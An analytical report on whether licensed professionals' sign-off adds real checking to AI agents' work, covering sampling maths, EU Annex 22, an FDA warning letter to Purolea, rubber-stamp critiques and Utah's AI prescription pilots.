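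The PCAOB got new leadership in early 2026 and asked the public what its priorities should be. Many responses put AI near the top, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). The board revised its agendas in September, but its *All Academics Updates* (2026), a list of announcements from July to 10 November, includes no guidance on AI. A PCAOB official quoted in Accounting Today's *PCAOB warns auditors about AI and PE* said that skepticism, judgment, supervision and review remain as fundamental as ever. US auditors who use agents therefore still work mostly under standards that predate those agents, as the accountants' society CalCPA also notes.

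### How many items the signer must examine

Suppose that a share p of an agent's tax returns contains a serious error. The chance that a random sample of n returns contains no bad ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. A signer who wants to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 per cent of returns are bad needs a sample large enough that an agent with a 1 per cent error rate would pass no more than 5 times in 100:

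0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The signer must therefore examine 299 returns and find nothing wrong. A signer willing to accept one bad return in the sample must plan to examine 473.

This assumes that the examiner recognises every bad return. The *detection rate* is the share of errors that a reviewer finds. If it is 60 per cent, the chance of finding a bad return on each draw falls from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent. The condition becomes 0.994ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and the signer needs 498 clean returns. If the examiner stopped at 299, the signer could claim only that fewer than about 1.7 per cent are bad. The table gives the number of items needed for three error rates if the examiner finds no errors.

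| Claim at 95 per cent confidence | Examiner finds every error | Examiner finds 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 per cent are bad | 59 | 99 |
| Fewer than 1 per cent are bad | 299 | 498 |
| Fewer than 0.1 per cent are bad | 2,995 | 4,992 |

Testing the agent's controls can reduce these sample sizes. If the firm automatically checks each return against its source documents, and has good evidence that the check misses no more than 30 per cent of errors, the auditors' formula allows the sample about a 17 per cent chance of missing a problem instead of 5 per cent. The sample then falls from 299 to 179. The firm has to measure the 30 per cent figure, because the reduction depends on it.

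A clean sample of 299 returns is good evidence about the agent's error rate. An agent that gets 0.1 per cent of returns wrong would produce a clean sample about 74 per cent of the time, and an agent that gets 5 per cent wrong would almost never do so. The sample is much weaker evidence about any particular return. After a clean sample, the signer releases every return that nobody examined, good or bad. A client who wants to know whether their own return is right learns only how often the agent gets returns wrong in general.

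Whether that is enough depends on how much harm one bad item can do. A tax firm might accept an error rate just under 1 per cent, because clients can amend a return. An engineering firm could not accept that rate for bridges, and ruling out a rate of 0.1 per cent would take more designs than most firms produce.

### Why agent work is harder to sample

These calculations work best when the items are similar and their errors are unrelated. Tablets from one press nearly meet these conditions, but an agent may make the same mistake on every task of a certain kind. Suppose the signer picks 30 clients and examines ten documents for each. Each client's documents share a template, so the agent gets all ten right or all ten wrong. The signer has read 300 documents but has only 30 independent results, which support a claim that fewer than about 10 per cent are bad.

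Choosing documents at random from the whole set avoids that mistake, but it can still miss a small group. If only five of the 2,000 clients have a certain type of foreign pension and the agent gets all five returns wrong, a random sample of 299 has a 44 per cent chance of including none of them. The signer could truthfully say that fewer than 1 per cent of the returns were wrong, even though the return of every client with that pension was wrong.

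In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a problem of this kind at a drug company. The company used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations from good manufacturing practice, and its quality team approved each rating. A later review by site showed that the tool had always rated deviations at one site as medium or low, although some should have been high. The tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and looked for words such as "sterile", but this site did packaging.

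Every rating had looked plausible to the person who approved it, and reviewers saw the error only when they compared several months of results. The case partly supports reliance on a tested system, because analysing the process revealed what item-by-item approval had missed. It also shows that the analysis must separate the results by group. If a tax firm wanted 299 clean returns for each of ten types of client, it would need 2,990, more than the 2,000 it prepares in a season.

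The tasks may also have little in common. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that accurately summarising past manufacturing faults does not show that an agent can find the cause of a new one. The signer would learn very little about the agent's diagnoses from a thousand good summaries.

Finally, the evidence applies to the version that the signer tested. An engineering firm whose agent completes 60 designs a month would need five months to collect 299. If the vendor replaced the underlying model in the fourth month, the firm would have to start again, or show that the change didn't matter. Drapeau notes that the customer may not be able to see when a vendor-hosted model changes.

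Supporters of reliance have a good answer to part of this. Because an agent is software, a firm can keep several hundred old cases with known answers and rerun them on each new version, perhaps overnight. A drug company cannot repeat a year's production that way. Where the answers are numbers, a computer can compare the results and detect close to 100 per cent of wrong answers.

This works well for a tax return, which usually has a correct total, but less well for a building design, where many answers are acceptable and a person must judge each one. The firm also needs cases that the vendor did not use in training, because a model may have memorised the answers, and Drapeau argues that customers often cannot prove that it has. Reliance is therefore most convincing when a firm has a large volume of similar work with answers it can check, and a vendor that announces its changes.

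### Generative AI in drug manufacturing

Pharmaceutical regulators have the longest experience of relying on tested processes, but their first draft rules on AI do not extend that reliance to generative AI in critical applications. In July 2025 the European Commission and PIC/S, an organisation through which drug inspectorates cooperate, published the draft *Annex 22* for consultation. *Annex 22* covers models used in critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must be static, meaning they do not learn during use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs always give identical outputs. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". When they are used in other applications, trained and qualified staff must be responsible for ensuring that the output is suitable.

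The draft sets detailed conditions for relying on the models it does allow. A company must describe what the model is for, divide the possible inputs into subgroups where this makes sense, and test the model on enough cases from each. It must set the pass mark before testing, at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. It must keep the test data away from the developers, watch for changes in performance and inputs, and justify any decision not to retest after a change.

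Under the draft, a company may also test a model less if a person makes the final decision. In return, it must monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process, and may have to review every output. Testing the model and checking its work can therefore partly replace each other. The company saves on testing only if the person is good at finding the model's errors, and few companies have measured how well their reviewers do this.

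Drapeau calls the draft's controls sound but thinks companies would struggle to apply several of them to generative AI as written. He is less concerned that answers vary than that a language model can be fluent and wrong without any sign of doubt. He also sees problems in the vendor's changes and the unknown training data. People give different answers on different days too, and GMP manages this through training, procedures and monitoring instead of requiring people to be deterministic. Randomness alone is indeed no reason to exclude a system, since sampling can measure a process with random errors.

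The regulators have since reopened the question. According to European Medicines Agency (2026) notes of a February meeting, industry representatives asked for a more flexible approach that would allow generative AI in critical uses under a strong risk-based framework. The agency received about 1,300 comments on the draft. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* (2026) reports that many respondents opposed a blanket ban on particular technologies and wanted the rules to depend on the intended use and the controls around it.

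The agency held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July to hear from experts. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) includes questions about whether guardrails can reliably prevent or contain fabricated data, how they can remain effective when the model changes, and what human oversight a company would still need. It also includes the question of whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. According to Drapeau, the inspectors' working group aimed to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026. On 4 November, Bhandari wrote that the annex was still a consultation draft, so the published position remains that generative AI should not be used for critical purposes.

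### The Purolea warning letter

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has confronted a company that had already relied on AI agents. Purolea Cosmetics Lab, in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic products, including some labelled for shingles and genital herpes. Inspectors visited in October 2025 and found insects and filth in the building. The company had released products without testing them for microbes, and its quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed the batch records before release. In the US, this unit approves or rejects drugs, rather than an individual QP.

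In *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, the FDA reports that the company told inspectors it had used AI agents to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. The inspectors pointed out that Purolea had distributed its drugs without first carrying out process validation, the legally required work of showing that a manufacturing process reliably gives the intended result. Purolea replied that it had not known about the requirement because the AI agent had never told it.

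The FDA did not accept this. It found that Purolea had broken the rule that makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting specifications and procedures, because nobody had made sure that the AI-generated documents were accurate and complied with GMP. If the company resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an agent. Manufacturing Chemist (2026) describes the letter as probably the first enforcement action to name AI misuse as a manufacturing violation. A lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said the letter did not mean the agency opposed AI.

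The case is weak evidence against reliance as its supporters describe it, because Purolea had no tested system to rely on. The FDA similarly criticized the company for accepting its ingredient suppliers' certificates of analysis without checking at suitable intervals that the suppliers' tests were reliable. US rules let a manufacturer rely on a supplier's tests if it does that checking and runs at least one identity test of its own.

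For AI output, however, the FDA asked for a person to clear every item, with no allowance for sampling. This may be because of the type of document involved. A specification or master production record sets the standard for every later batch, so one error can affect thousands of packages, and a manufacturer has few enough of these documents to read them all. A firm might sensibly require full review of the templates and instructions that an agent writes, and sample the routine work that follows from them.

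Even full review might not have helped Purolea, because the agent's most serious known failure was omitting process validation from its documents. Someone who only compared those documents with one another would not have seen that it was missing. A QP, who must know the manufacturing steps in detail, would have expected to see it. The FDA's remedy would work only if the person clearing the documents knew the rules well enough to notice the omission.

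## The view that sign-off becomes a rubber stamp

The FDA's warning letter would have a competent person review the work of Purolea's AI agents before it affects the company's medicines. Critics of such requirements think the reviewer often lacks the time, knowledge or authority to change what a machine produces, so the signature shows only that somebody signed. Most of their evidence comes from pilots, benefits officers and drivers of test cars, whose work differs in important ways from that of engineers and accountants.

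Some of the critics' complaints concern the signer, who may take the blame for a failure they could not have prevented. Others concern the public, who may trust a bad system because a person appears to be in charge of it. Solving one problem doesn't solve the other, because a firm could pay all of a signer's legal costs and still mislead people who see the signature.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people can shield automated systems from blame, much as a car's crumple zone shields the driver from the full force of a crash. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, and the technology keeps its reputation.

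One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and more than a third of the core melted. A relief valve had stuck open, but the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, and the tank that operators used as a guide stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. A presidential commission found these wider problems but concluded that the accident would have been minor except for human failures. Newspapers had blamed the operators from the start.

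Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control in less than five minutes. Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the part, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots.

Aviation rules make this outcome likely. For decades, US regulations have made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and given them final authority over it, even though software now does most of the flying on many trips. Regulators also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed.

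The vendor of an AI agent could create the same arrangement by contract. If the contract required a licensed professional to review every output, any error that reached a client would count as a failure of review. According to the law article *Humans Outside the Loop*, contractual limits on liability already distance the companies that create AI products from the harm those products cause. It proposes moving liability from the person in the loop to people outside it.

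A self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had misidentified her, Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking, and the safety driver was looking down. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged the company.

Blame does not always fall this way. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer's software instead of the technicians. Elish notes that the harm came to light slowly and that the technicians had almost no way of knowing about the fault. An error in an agent's building design would usually emerge slowly too, which would give investigators time to look beyond the signer, but the seal would already have identified the signer as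 responsible.

Defenders of sign-off reply that an engineer with a finished design is in a much better position than a pilot in a stall, because the engineer can wait until tomorrow or refuse to sign. If employers and licensing boards protect that right to refuse, signers take on responsibility by choice. Elish herself accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, because machines cannot answer to society as people can.

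*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) offers a test of when it is fair to blame the person who signs off. A person may legitimately be responsible for a decision if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make it. An engineer who controls their own schedule could pass this test. An accountant with 40 returns to approve by the evening probably could not, and a right to refuse would not help much, because the accountant would not know which returns to refuse.

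### Cover for faulty tools

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, is more concerned about the people a bad decision affects. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for a person to oversee an algorithm and found that people are generally unable to do the oversight expected of them. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by legitimising faulty tools. An agency that cannot show that its algorithm is accurate can still say that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, officials can blame front-line staff, and Green gives examples from Detroit and Austria.

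Workload is part of the reason. Green told the Financial Times that the people who review banned Gmail accounts have many cases and a tight schedule, as quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS that accused people of benefit fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often didn't check, and took money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not answer. Crootof and colleagues recount an audit that found 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong when no human took part, and 44 per cent were wrong when a person had reviewed the case.

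Both sides can use these figures. In terms of the earlier formula, human review raised the odds that an accusation was correct from about 0.08 to about 1.3, a factor of 17, if the two groups of cases were otherwise alike, which they may not have been. But almost half of the accusations the agency made after human review were still false. Michigan settled a class action by agreeing to involve a person in every fraud finding. Green worries about this kind of policy, because the agency's own record showed how many errors human review had let through.

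Defenders of sign-off can point out that chief engineers, auditors and QPs already sign for work they did not do. Licensed professionals also have more training than many officials who oversee government algorithms, and they have a professional duty to refuse bad work. Many of those algorithms predict how a person will behave, and an official often can't check the prediction at the time, whereas an accountant can trace a figure on a tax return to a wage statement.

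These differences limit how far Green's findings apply to licensed work. But a chief engineer knows roughly how often the department makes mistakes, and few signers know this about an agent. Green's alternative would address this gap by requiring institutions to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that people can oversee it, before they adopt it. A firm could do the same by measuring how many of an agent's errors its signers catch, and it would still have a reason to require the signature.

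### Nine reasons for having a human there

Regulators often add a person to an automated system without deciding what the person is for. Crootof and colleagues trace this habit to lists, first drawn up in the 1950s, of what people and machines each do better. Such lists suggest that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both, but in practice the person can end up with work that people do badly, such as staying alert while a reliable machine runs.

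They identify nine jobs that a human in the loop may have. Six are directly relevant to sign-off, and the table shows how each applies to a signer who has not read the work.

| Job | What the signer needs | Can someone do it without reading the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct errors | The skill and time to find them, and the power to change the result | No |
| Give reasons for the result | Insight into how the system reached it | No |
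| Answer for any harm | Power, information, judgment and time, if the blame is to be fair | Yes, but unfairly |
| Slow the system down | Only human speed | To some extent |
| Show that somebody has done something | Only presence | Yes |
| Keep a professional employed | Only presence | Yes |

A client who sees a seal probably assumes that the signer was there to correct errors. But the firm may gain as much from a signer who only absorbs the blame, whom Elish and Tim Hwang have called a "liability sponge". Crootof and colleagues explain that if the law holds the person involved at the time liable, companies have an incentive to include someone even if that person cannot affect the outcome. In their example, a doctor who follows bad advice from a diagnostic algorithm is more likely to be liable than its developer, so the developer has a reason not to build a system that makes the diagnosis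 itself.

Crootof and colleagues suspect that professionals sometimes defend their jobs by claiming that only they can correct a machine's errors. The claim may still be true. Professional bodies have their own interests, though, so when a licensing board or professional society insists on human review of AI work, it is reasonable to ask for evidence that the review finds errors.

The obvious reply is to define the signer's job with a rule that a seal on agent-produced work means the signer looked for errors. The rule could also require enough time for that. European data protection guidance already takes a similar approach to automated decisions, counting human involvement only if it is more than a token gesture and the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But an outsider could not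 tell from the seal whether the signer had met the duty, as with the CPA's signature on a tax return.

### When nobody can change the decision

The economist Dan Davies calls it an *accountability sink* when an organisation hands decisions to a procedure, so that the public can't reach anyone who made the decision or can change it. Crootof and colleagues describe a clerk at a motor vehicle office who can only tell a complaining customer that the computer won't allow anything else. An accountability sink leaves nobody to blame, unlike a moral crumple zone, which puts too much blame on one person.

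Sign-off on agent-produced work could make the signer a scapegoat or let everyone involved deny responsibility. After a serious error, a firm might dismiss the accountant who signed and carry on as before. Or the accountant might say that the firm had approved the agent, the firm might blame the vendor, and the vendor might point to a contract that required professional review, leaving the client with a signature but nobody who accepted responsibility.

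The writer Cory Doctorow complains that putting a human in the loop has become the standard answer to any objection to using an imperfect AI for important decisions. Drawing on Green, he argues that people are very bad at supervising AI. He calls a person in that job a *reverse centaur*, meaning someone who assists a machine, usually at the machine's pace, whereas a centaur uses a machine to do more than they could alone.

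Two accountants can have the same software and both sign as CPAs, yet work with an AI agent in different ways. One gives the agent the data entry, decides the difficult points and finishes each return when satisfied with it. The other opens a queue of returns the agent has finished every morning and has to clear it by night. The distinction is useful because it draws attention to who sets the pace, which a firm's records would show.

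Defenders answer that blaming an imperfectly chosen person may be better than blaming no one. A named signer gives an injured client someone to pursue first, and gives at least one person inside the firm a reason to object. This is a good answer to the accountability sink, but a limited one, because the company itself can usually be held responsible, as in the Air Canada case. An individual signature adds most when the company has dissolved or cannot pay, or when a licensing board needs to stop a careless person from doing the same thing elsewhere.

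### Can a signature reduce scrutiny?

Together, these criticisms suggest a stronger claim, that requiring a signature can leave work less examined than requiring none. The argument runs as follows:

1. Agents produce more work than the signer has time to read.
2. The signer cannot refuse to sign unread work without paying a price, such as a missed deadline or a lost job.
3. Readers trust signed work as though the signer had checked it, so they check it less themselves.
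4. Therefore signed work receives less scrutiny overall than unsigned work would.

The first three steps are empirical, and a firm could measure the first. A signer who spends two minutes on each page needs ten hours to read a 300-page specification, and so can read four in a 40-hour week. If agents deliver 12 a week, the signer can read a third of them. Cases of people signing more documents than they could read are also easy to find.

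The risk a reviewer takes by refusing to sign off depends on the employer. According to one account that Elish cites, managers at Three Mile Island treated safety regulations as empty bureaucracy, which may have discouraged worried operators from speaking up. Some employers give reviewers real authority and protect whistleblowers.

Evidence for the third step is indirect. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. Involving a human may therefore make a decision more acceptable, whatever the human does. But the study also found that the source of the data mattered far more than who or what made the decision, and it did not test whether people check signed documents less carefully.

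Even if all three steps are true, the conclusion does not follow without knowing the amounts. Take the earlier example of 1,000 documents, 50 of them bad. Clients who receive them unsigned check for themselves and find 40 per cent of the errors, which leaves 30 bad documents. If a signature reassures the clients so much that they find only 10 per cent, and the signer reads nothing, 45 bad documents remain. The signature has made things worse. The signer would have to find a third of the errors just to get back to 30. In general, a signature reduces the number of errors only if

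signer's detection rate > (u − s) ÷ (1 − s),

where u is the share of errors that readers find in unsigned work and s is the share they find in signed work. Experiments on reviewers can show whether signers reach a level like this.

The result depends heavily on who the readers are. Someone driving over a bridge finds no errors in its design with or without a seal, so even a poor signer does no harm. A building department or a lender's engineer might find many errors, and could do damage by checking less carefully because of the seal. The critics' conclusion is therefore most plausible when expert readers treat a seal as a reason to skip their own checks. It also applies inside the firm if managers spend less on testing an agent because a signer will look at the results.

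Defenders can try to make the first two steps false. A cap on how much one person may sign would deal with the first, and legal protection for people who refuse to sign would weaken the second. But a cap, like the responsible-charge rule, would limit what a firm gains from using an agent.

### Insurance

A professional's signature is worth more to a client when insurance backs it. Suppose an engineer practicing alone signs a faulty design that costs the client $2 million. If the engineer has adequate insurance, the client can recover the loss. If the policy excludes the claim and the engineer has $300,000, the client can recover at most $300,000, and the engineer is ruined.

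In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims linked to AI. Berkley's wording would exclude claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG told the newspaper it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. The requests show that insurers are worried, but they don't show how many engineers or accountants have lost cover. Even so, a signer would be unwise to seal agent-produced work without reading their policy, and a client might reasonably ask about it.

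Defenders can reply that insurers may cover AI work once they have evidence about how well a system performs. Crootof and colleagues note that the eye-disease test IDx-DR, one of the few systems that give a medical diagnosis without a doctor, has its own malpractice insurance. In that case the insurance covers the system, and no individual has to sign for a result they did not produce. For ordinary professional work, an insurer could instead make cover depend on how many items a person signs and what checks they record.

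### Who will sign in twenty years?

Engineers need experience to get a licence, and they have traditionally gained much of it by doing the calculations and first drafts that agents can now do. An engineer who has only approved an agent's calculations might hold a licence without being able to recognise a wrong calculation.

The crash of Flight 447 is a warning about deskilling. Two of its three pilots were relatively junior and had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor systems more than they fly. When the plane stalled, they did not point the nose down, which is the standard recovery. Elish reports that deskilling may have been a primary reason, and research on automation has found that skills decline when machines take over a task. This evidence is about pilots, though, and mostly about skills that people had and then lost. The effect on accountants or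 engineers who never acquired the skill may be worse, but it would be harder to observe.

The shortage would also take years to appear. A firm with 20 signers who each sign for 20 years needs one new signer a year. If one junior in four stays and qualifies, it must hire four juniors a year. If agents then take over the junior work and the firm hires only one junior a year, the number of signers stays at 20 until the juniors already in training have qualified. After that, the firm loses one signer a year and gains one every four years, and it cannot quickly hire replacements if its competitors have made the same choice.

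Defenders' practical answer is to train juniors deliberately. Firms could have them work through old projects without AI and compare their answers with the known results, and licensing boards could require a minimum amount of unaided practice. Agents might help by producing exercises and explaining mistakes. But this training earns no fees, and a junior who has finished it can leave for a competitor, so firms may underinvest in it unless boards make it a condition of the licence.

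## The view that proven agents need no individual signature

A shortage of future signers would matter less if some agent work did not need a signer. Supporters of this view would have a public body test an AI system, approve it for a narrow task and monitor its results. The system could then release its work without anyone signing each item. They agree with much of the case against rubber-stamping, but they would rather remove a signature that adds no real check than ask the signer to review more carefully.

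### How a signature can make good work worse

A signer can miss an error, but can also reject or delay work that was right. As an agent improves, the signer has fewer errors to find and just as much good work to spoil. Signing reduces the number of wrong results only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f,

where e is the agent's error rate, d is the signer's detection rate and f is the share of good items that the signer wrongly changes.

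Suppose the signer finds 60 per cent of errors and wrongly changes 1 per cent of good items. If 50 of 1,000 items are bad, the signer corrects 30 and spoils about 10. If only 5 are bad, the signer corrects 3 and still spoils about 10. With these figures, signing adds more errors than it removes once the error rate falls below about 1.6 per cent. At five minutes an item, the signer would also spend 83 hours to correct those three errors.

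This treats a missed error and a needless change as equally serious, which they often aren't. If a missed error does 20 times as much harm, the break-even error rate falls to about 0.08 per cent. The argument is therefore strongest for work where a single error does limited damage.

In medicine, there may also be nobody available to sign. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Alon Bergman describes a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. He argues that assistive AI can only help a clinic's existing clinicians do more, so only systems that work with little or no supervision add real capacity. Patients who face a wait of weeks or a drive of hours may get no care in the meantime if a doctor must sign.

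### Normal chest X-rays

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, software that reports chest X-rays on its own when it finds nothing abnormal and leaves the rest to a radiologist.

In a 2023 study in the journal Radiology, Louis Plesner and other Danish researchers tested commercial software for this task on the X-rays of 1,529 hospital patients. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays. The radiologists' original reports had missed more than a quarter of the abnormal X-rays, so a radiologist's signature did not guarantee a better result. But the software cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays.

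The software missed 0.9 per cent of the abnormal X-rays, but a patient whose X-ray it cleared would care more about the share of cleared X-rays that were abnormal. That share was 10 of 130, or nearly 8 per cent. It would be much lower in a group of mostly healthy people. A regulator who approves a system for "a low error rate" therefore has to specify which rate, and in which patients.

### Utah's prescription pilots

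Utah has the best-documented attempt to reduce individual sign-off in stages. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for a company if the agency that regulates the field agrees. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

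The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure for renewing a prescription. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label, and the software checks the details against a prescription database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests. It may renew a listed drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

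Physicians were to review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy received them, renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. With about 190 drugs on the list, the first 250 patients would have provided little more than one case per drug on average. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Utah has since removed two drugs and tightened the rule by requiring each group of medicines to reach 250 filled prescriptions before it can advance.

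Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent the physician asked for more information, such as laboratory results, but a second physician usually thought the request unnecessary. At least one of the two physicians approved 97 per cent of the recommended renewals. So about two thirds of the first physician's requests would have delayed a renewal that a colleague would approve, and opponents of universal sign-off point to this kind of delay.

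The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the record would still look complete and the reviewer would agree with it. A better test would have a clinician interview some of the patients again without seeing the AI's notes.

About three months after launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which physicians checked renewals before release. Its results up to then therefore could not show how safe unsigned renewals would be.

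In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused a day later. The Utah Department of Commerce argued in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already operating safely because a licensed physician reviewed every refill. This was a fair answer about the first phase, but the later phases would remove that review. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that renewals often require individual judgment, for example about whether a patient's condition has changed. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight.

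On 5 October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, began using AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, limited to eight creams and other topical medicines. Physicians check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before release and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10 per cent a month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that to advance, the system must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95 per cent of the time and miss no "hard stops", patients it must refer to a physician because they don't qualify for the drug.

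The second condition depends on how many patients who should be stopped turn up. If only 10 of the first 100 should be stopped, a system that misses one in four of them would still have about a 6 per cent chance of catching all 10. Nolla could address this by testing the system on invented patients who should be stopped. Acne creams are also a sensible place to start because their risk is low.

### The name that stays on the prescription

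Every prescription in these Utah pilots still goes out under the licence of a physician, who is the prescriber of record. According to HealthDay, Nolla's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that each prescription would carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it.

Under the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division will not discipline a provider who relies on the AI solely by being the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue. In the later phases, most prescriptions will bear the name of someone who has not checked them and whose licence is not at risk for being named. The division has agreed not to enforce parts of the law against these prescribers, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes their licensing standards as "untouched" and the standard of care may be unchanged.

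Supporters of system approval have as much reason to object to this as critics do, because it gives the false reassurance of a signature without the check. Utah reduces the risk of misleading people by requiring Doctronic to tell pharmacists which renewals came from an AI. A clearer label would name the approved system, the body that approved it and when the approval expires.

### Licensing the system

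In April 2026, Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a fuller replacement for individual sign-off in the medical journal JAMA. An AI system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, and pass any relevant specialist exams. It would then work under supervision in a particular clinic, much as a new doctor does in residency, while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would receive a licence for defined tasks in that setting, renewable every year or two. Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight to certify systems.

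The table compares this proposal with the Doctronic and Nolla pilots.

| What replaces the signature | Doctronic | Nolla | Proposed federal licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial before release | Physicians check 250 prescriptions in each drug group | Physicians check prescriptions for 100 patients | Exams, then supervised work on a set number of patients |
| Scope | Renewals of listed drugs | Eight topical acne medicines | Defined tasks in one setting |
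| Monitoring | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals a month | At least 10 per cent of prescriptions a month | Continuing, with renewal every year or two |
| Who decides whether it continues | The state office, which can end the pilot at any time | The state office, on the same terms | The new federal office |

The supervised period matters more than the exams. An exam question lists the patient's symptoms, but a working system has to get them from someone who may forget to mention one. Bergman also wants clinics to validate a system on their own patients, because a vendor's good results elsewhere may not carry over, and he cites a widely used sepsis warning model as an example.

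Utah officials are considering a similar licence. Their presentation to the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, lists a "digital residency" and a framework based on clinical trials among several possible long-term models. They also asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals, which suggests that reviewers of systems could become overloaded too.

A licence for an AI system is only as reliable as the people who examine the system. California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would require people who carry out AI audits under state law to enrol on a public register first, and would let anyone report an enrolled auditor for misconduct. The register would identify who is responsible for an assessment, but enrolment would be much weaker than an engineer's licence because it would not show that the auditor had passed an examination in the subject.

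### Where an error rate means something

An error rate is useful only if the next case resembles past cases and someone can find out which of those were wrong. Prescription renewals and standard tax returns come close to meeting both conditions. Renewals are common and raise much the same questions each time, and a pharmacist or patient may notice a mistake before it does lasting harm.

Even if an agent has designed 1,000 sound bridges, its record is little evidence that it will get the most important decisions right on a one-off design, such as an unusual span on soft ground. A flaw might also take decades to appear, and the agent would have designed many more bridges by then. A regulator could still approve the agent for repetitive parts of the job, such as sizing standard beams within set limits, and require an engineer in responsible charge to sign for the whole bridge.

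A new legal argument has no error rate either, because nobody knows whether it is right until a court rules, and a good argument can lose. An approved system might not need a signer to check that each quotation matches its source, but a lawyer should decide whether to make the argument and should sign it.

An agent can change even if its task is repetitive. A lawyer quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) warns that an agent the FDA approves in January might work very differently by July if it updates itself. Doctronic's co-founder has said that the company can "tune" its system to approve more renewals after physicians found some of its referrals overly cautious. This change might help patients, but the physicians' earlier agreement would then be evidence about a more cautious version. An approval should therefore cover a fixed version,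 and a significant change should send the system back to an earlier phase.

### Who answers for an approved system

If Doctronic's AI follows its approved procedure, renews a listed drug and harms the patient, the patient can still sue, and the company is fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system. The state can also cancel the pilot, which protects every later patient, whereas suspending a careless doctor protects only that doctor's patients.

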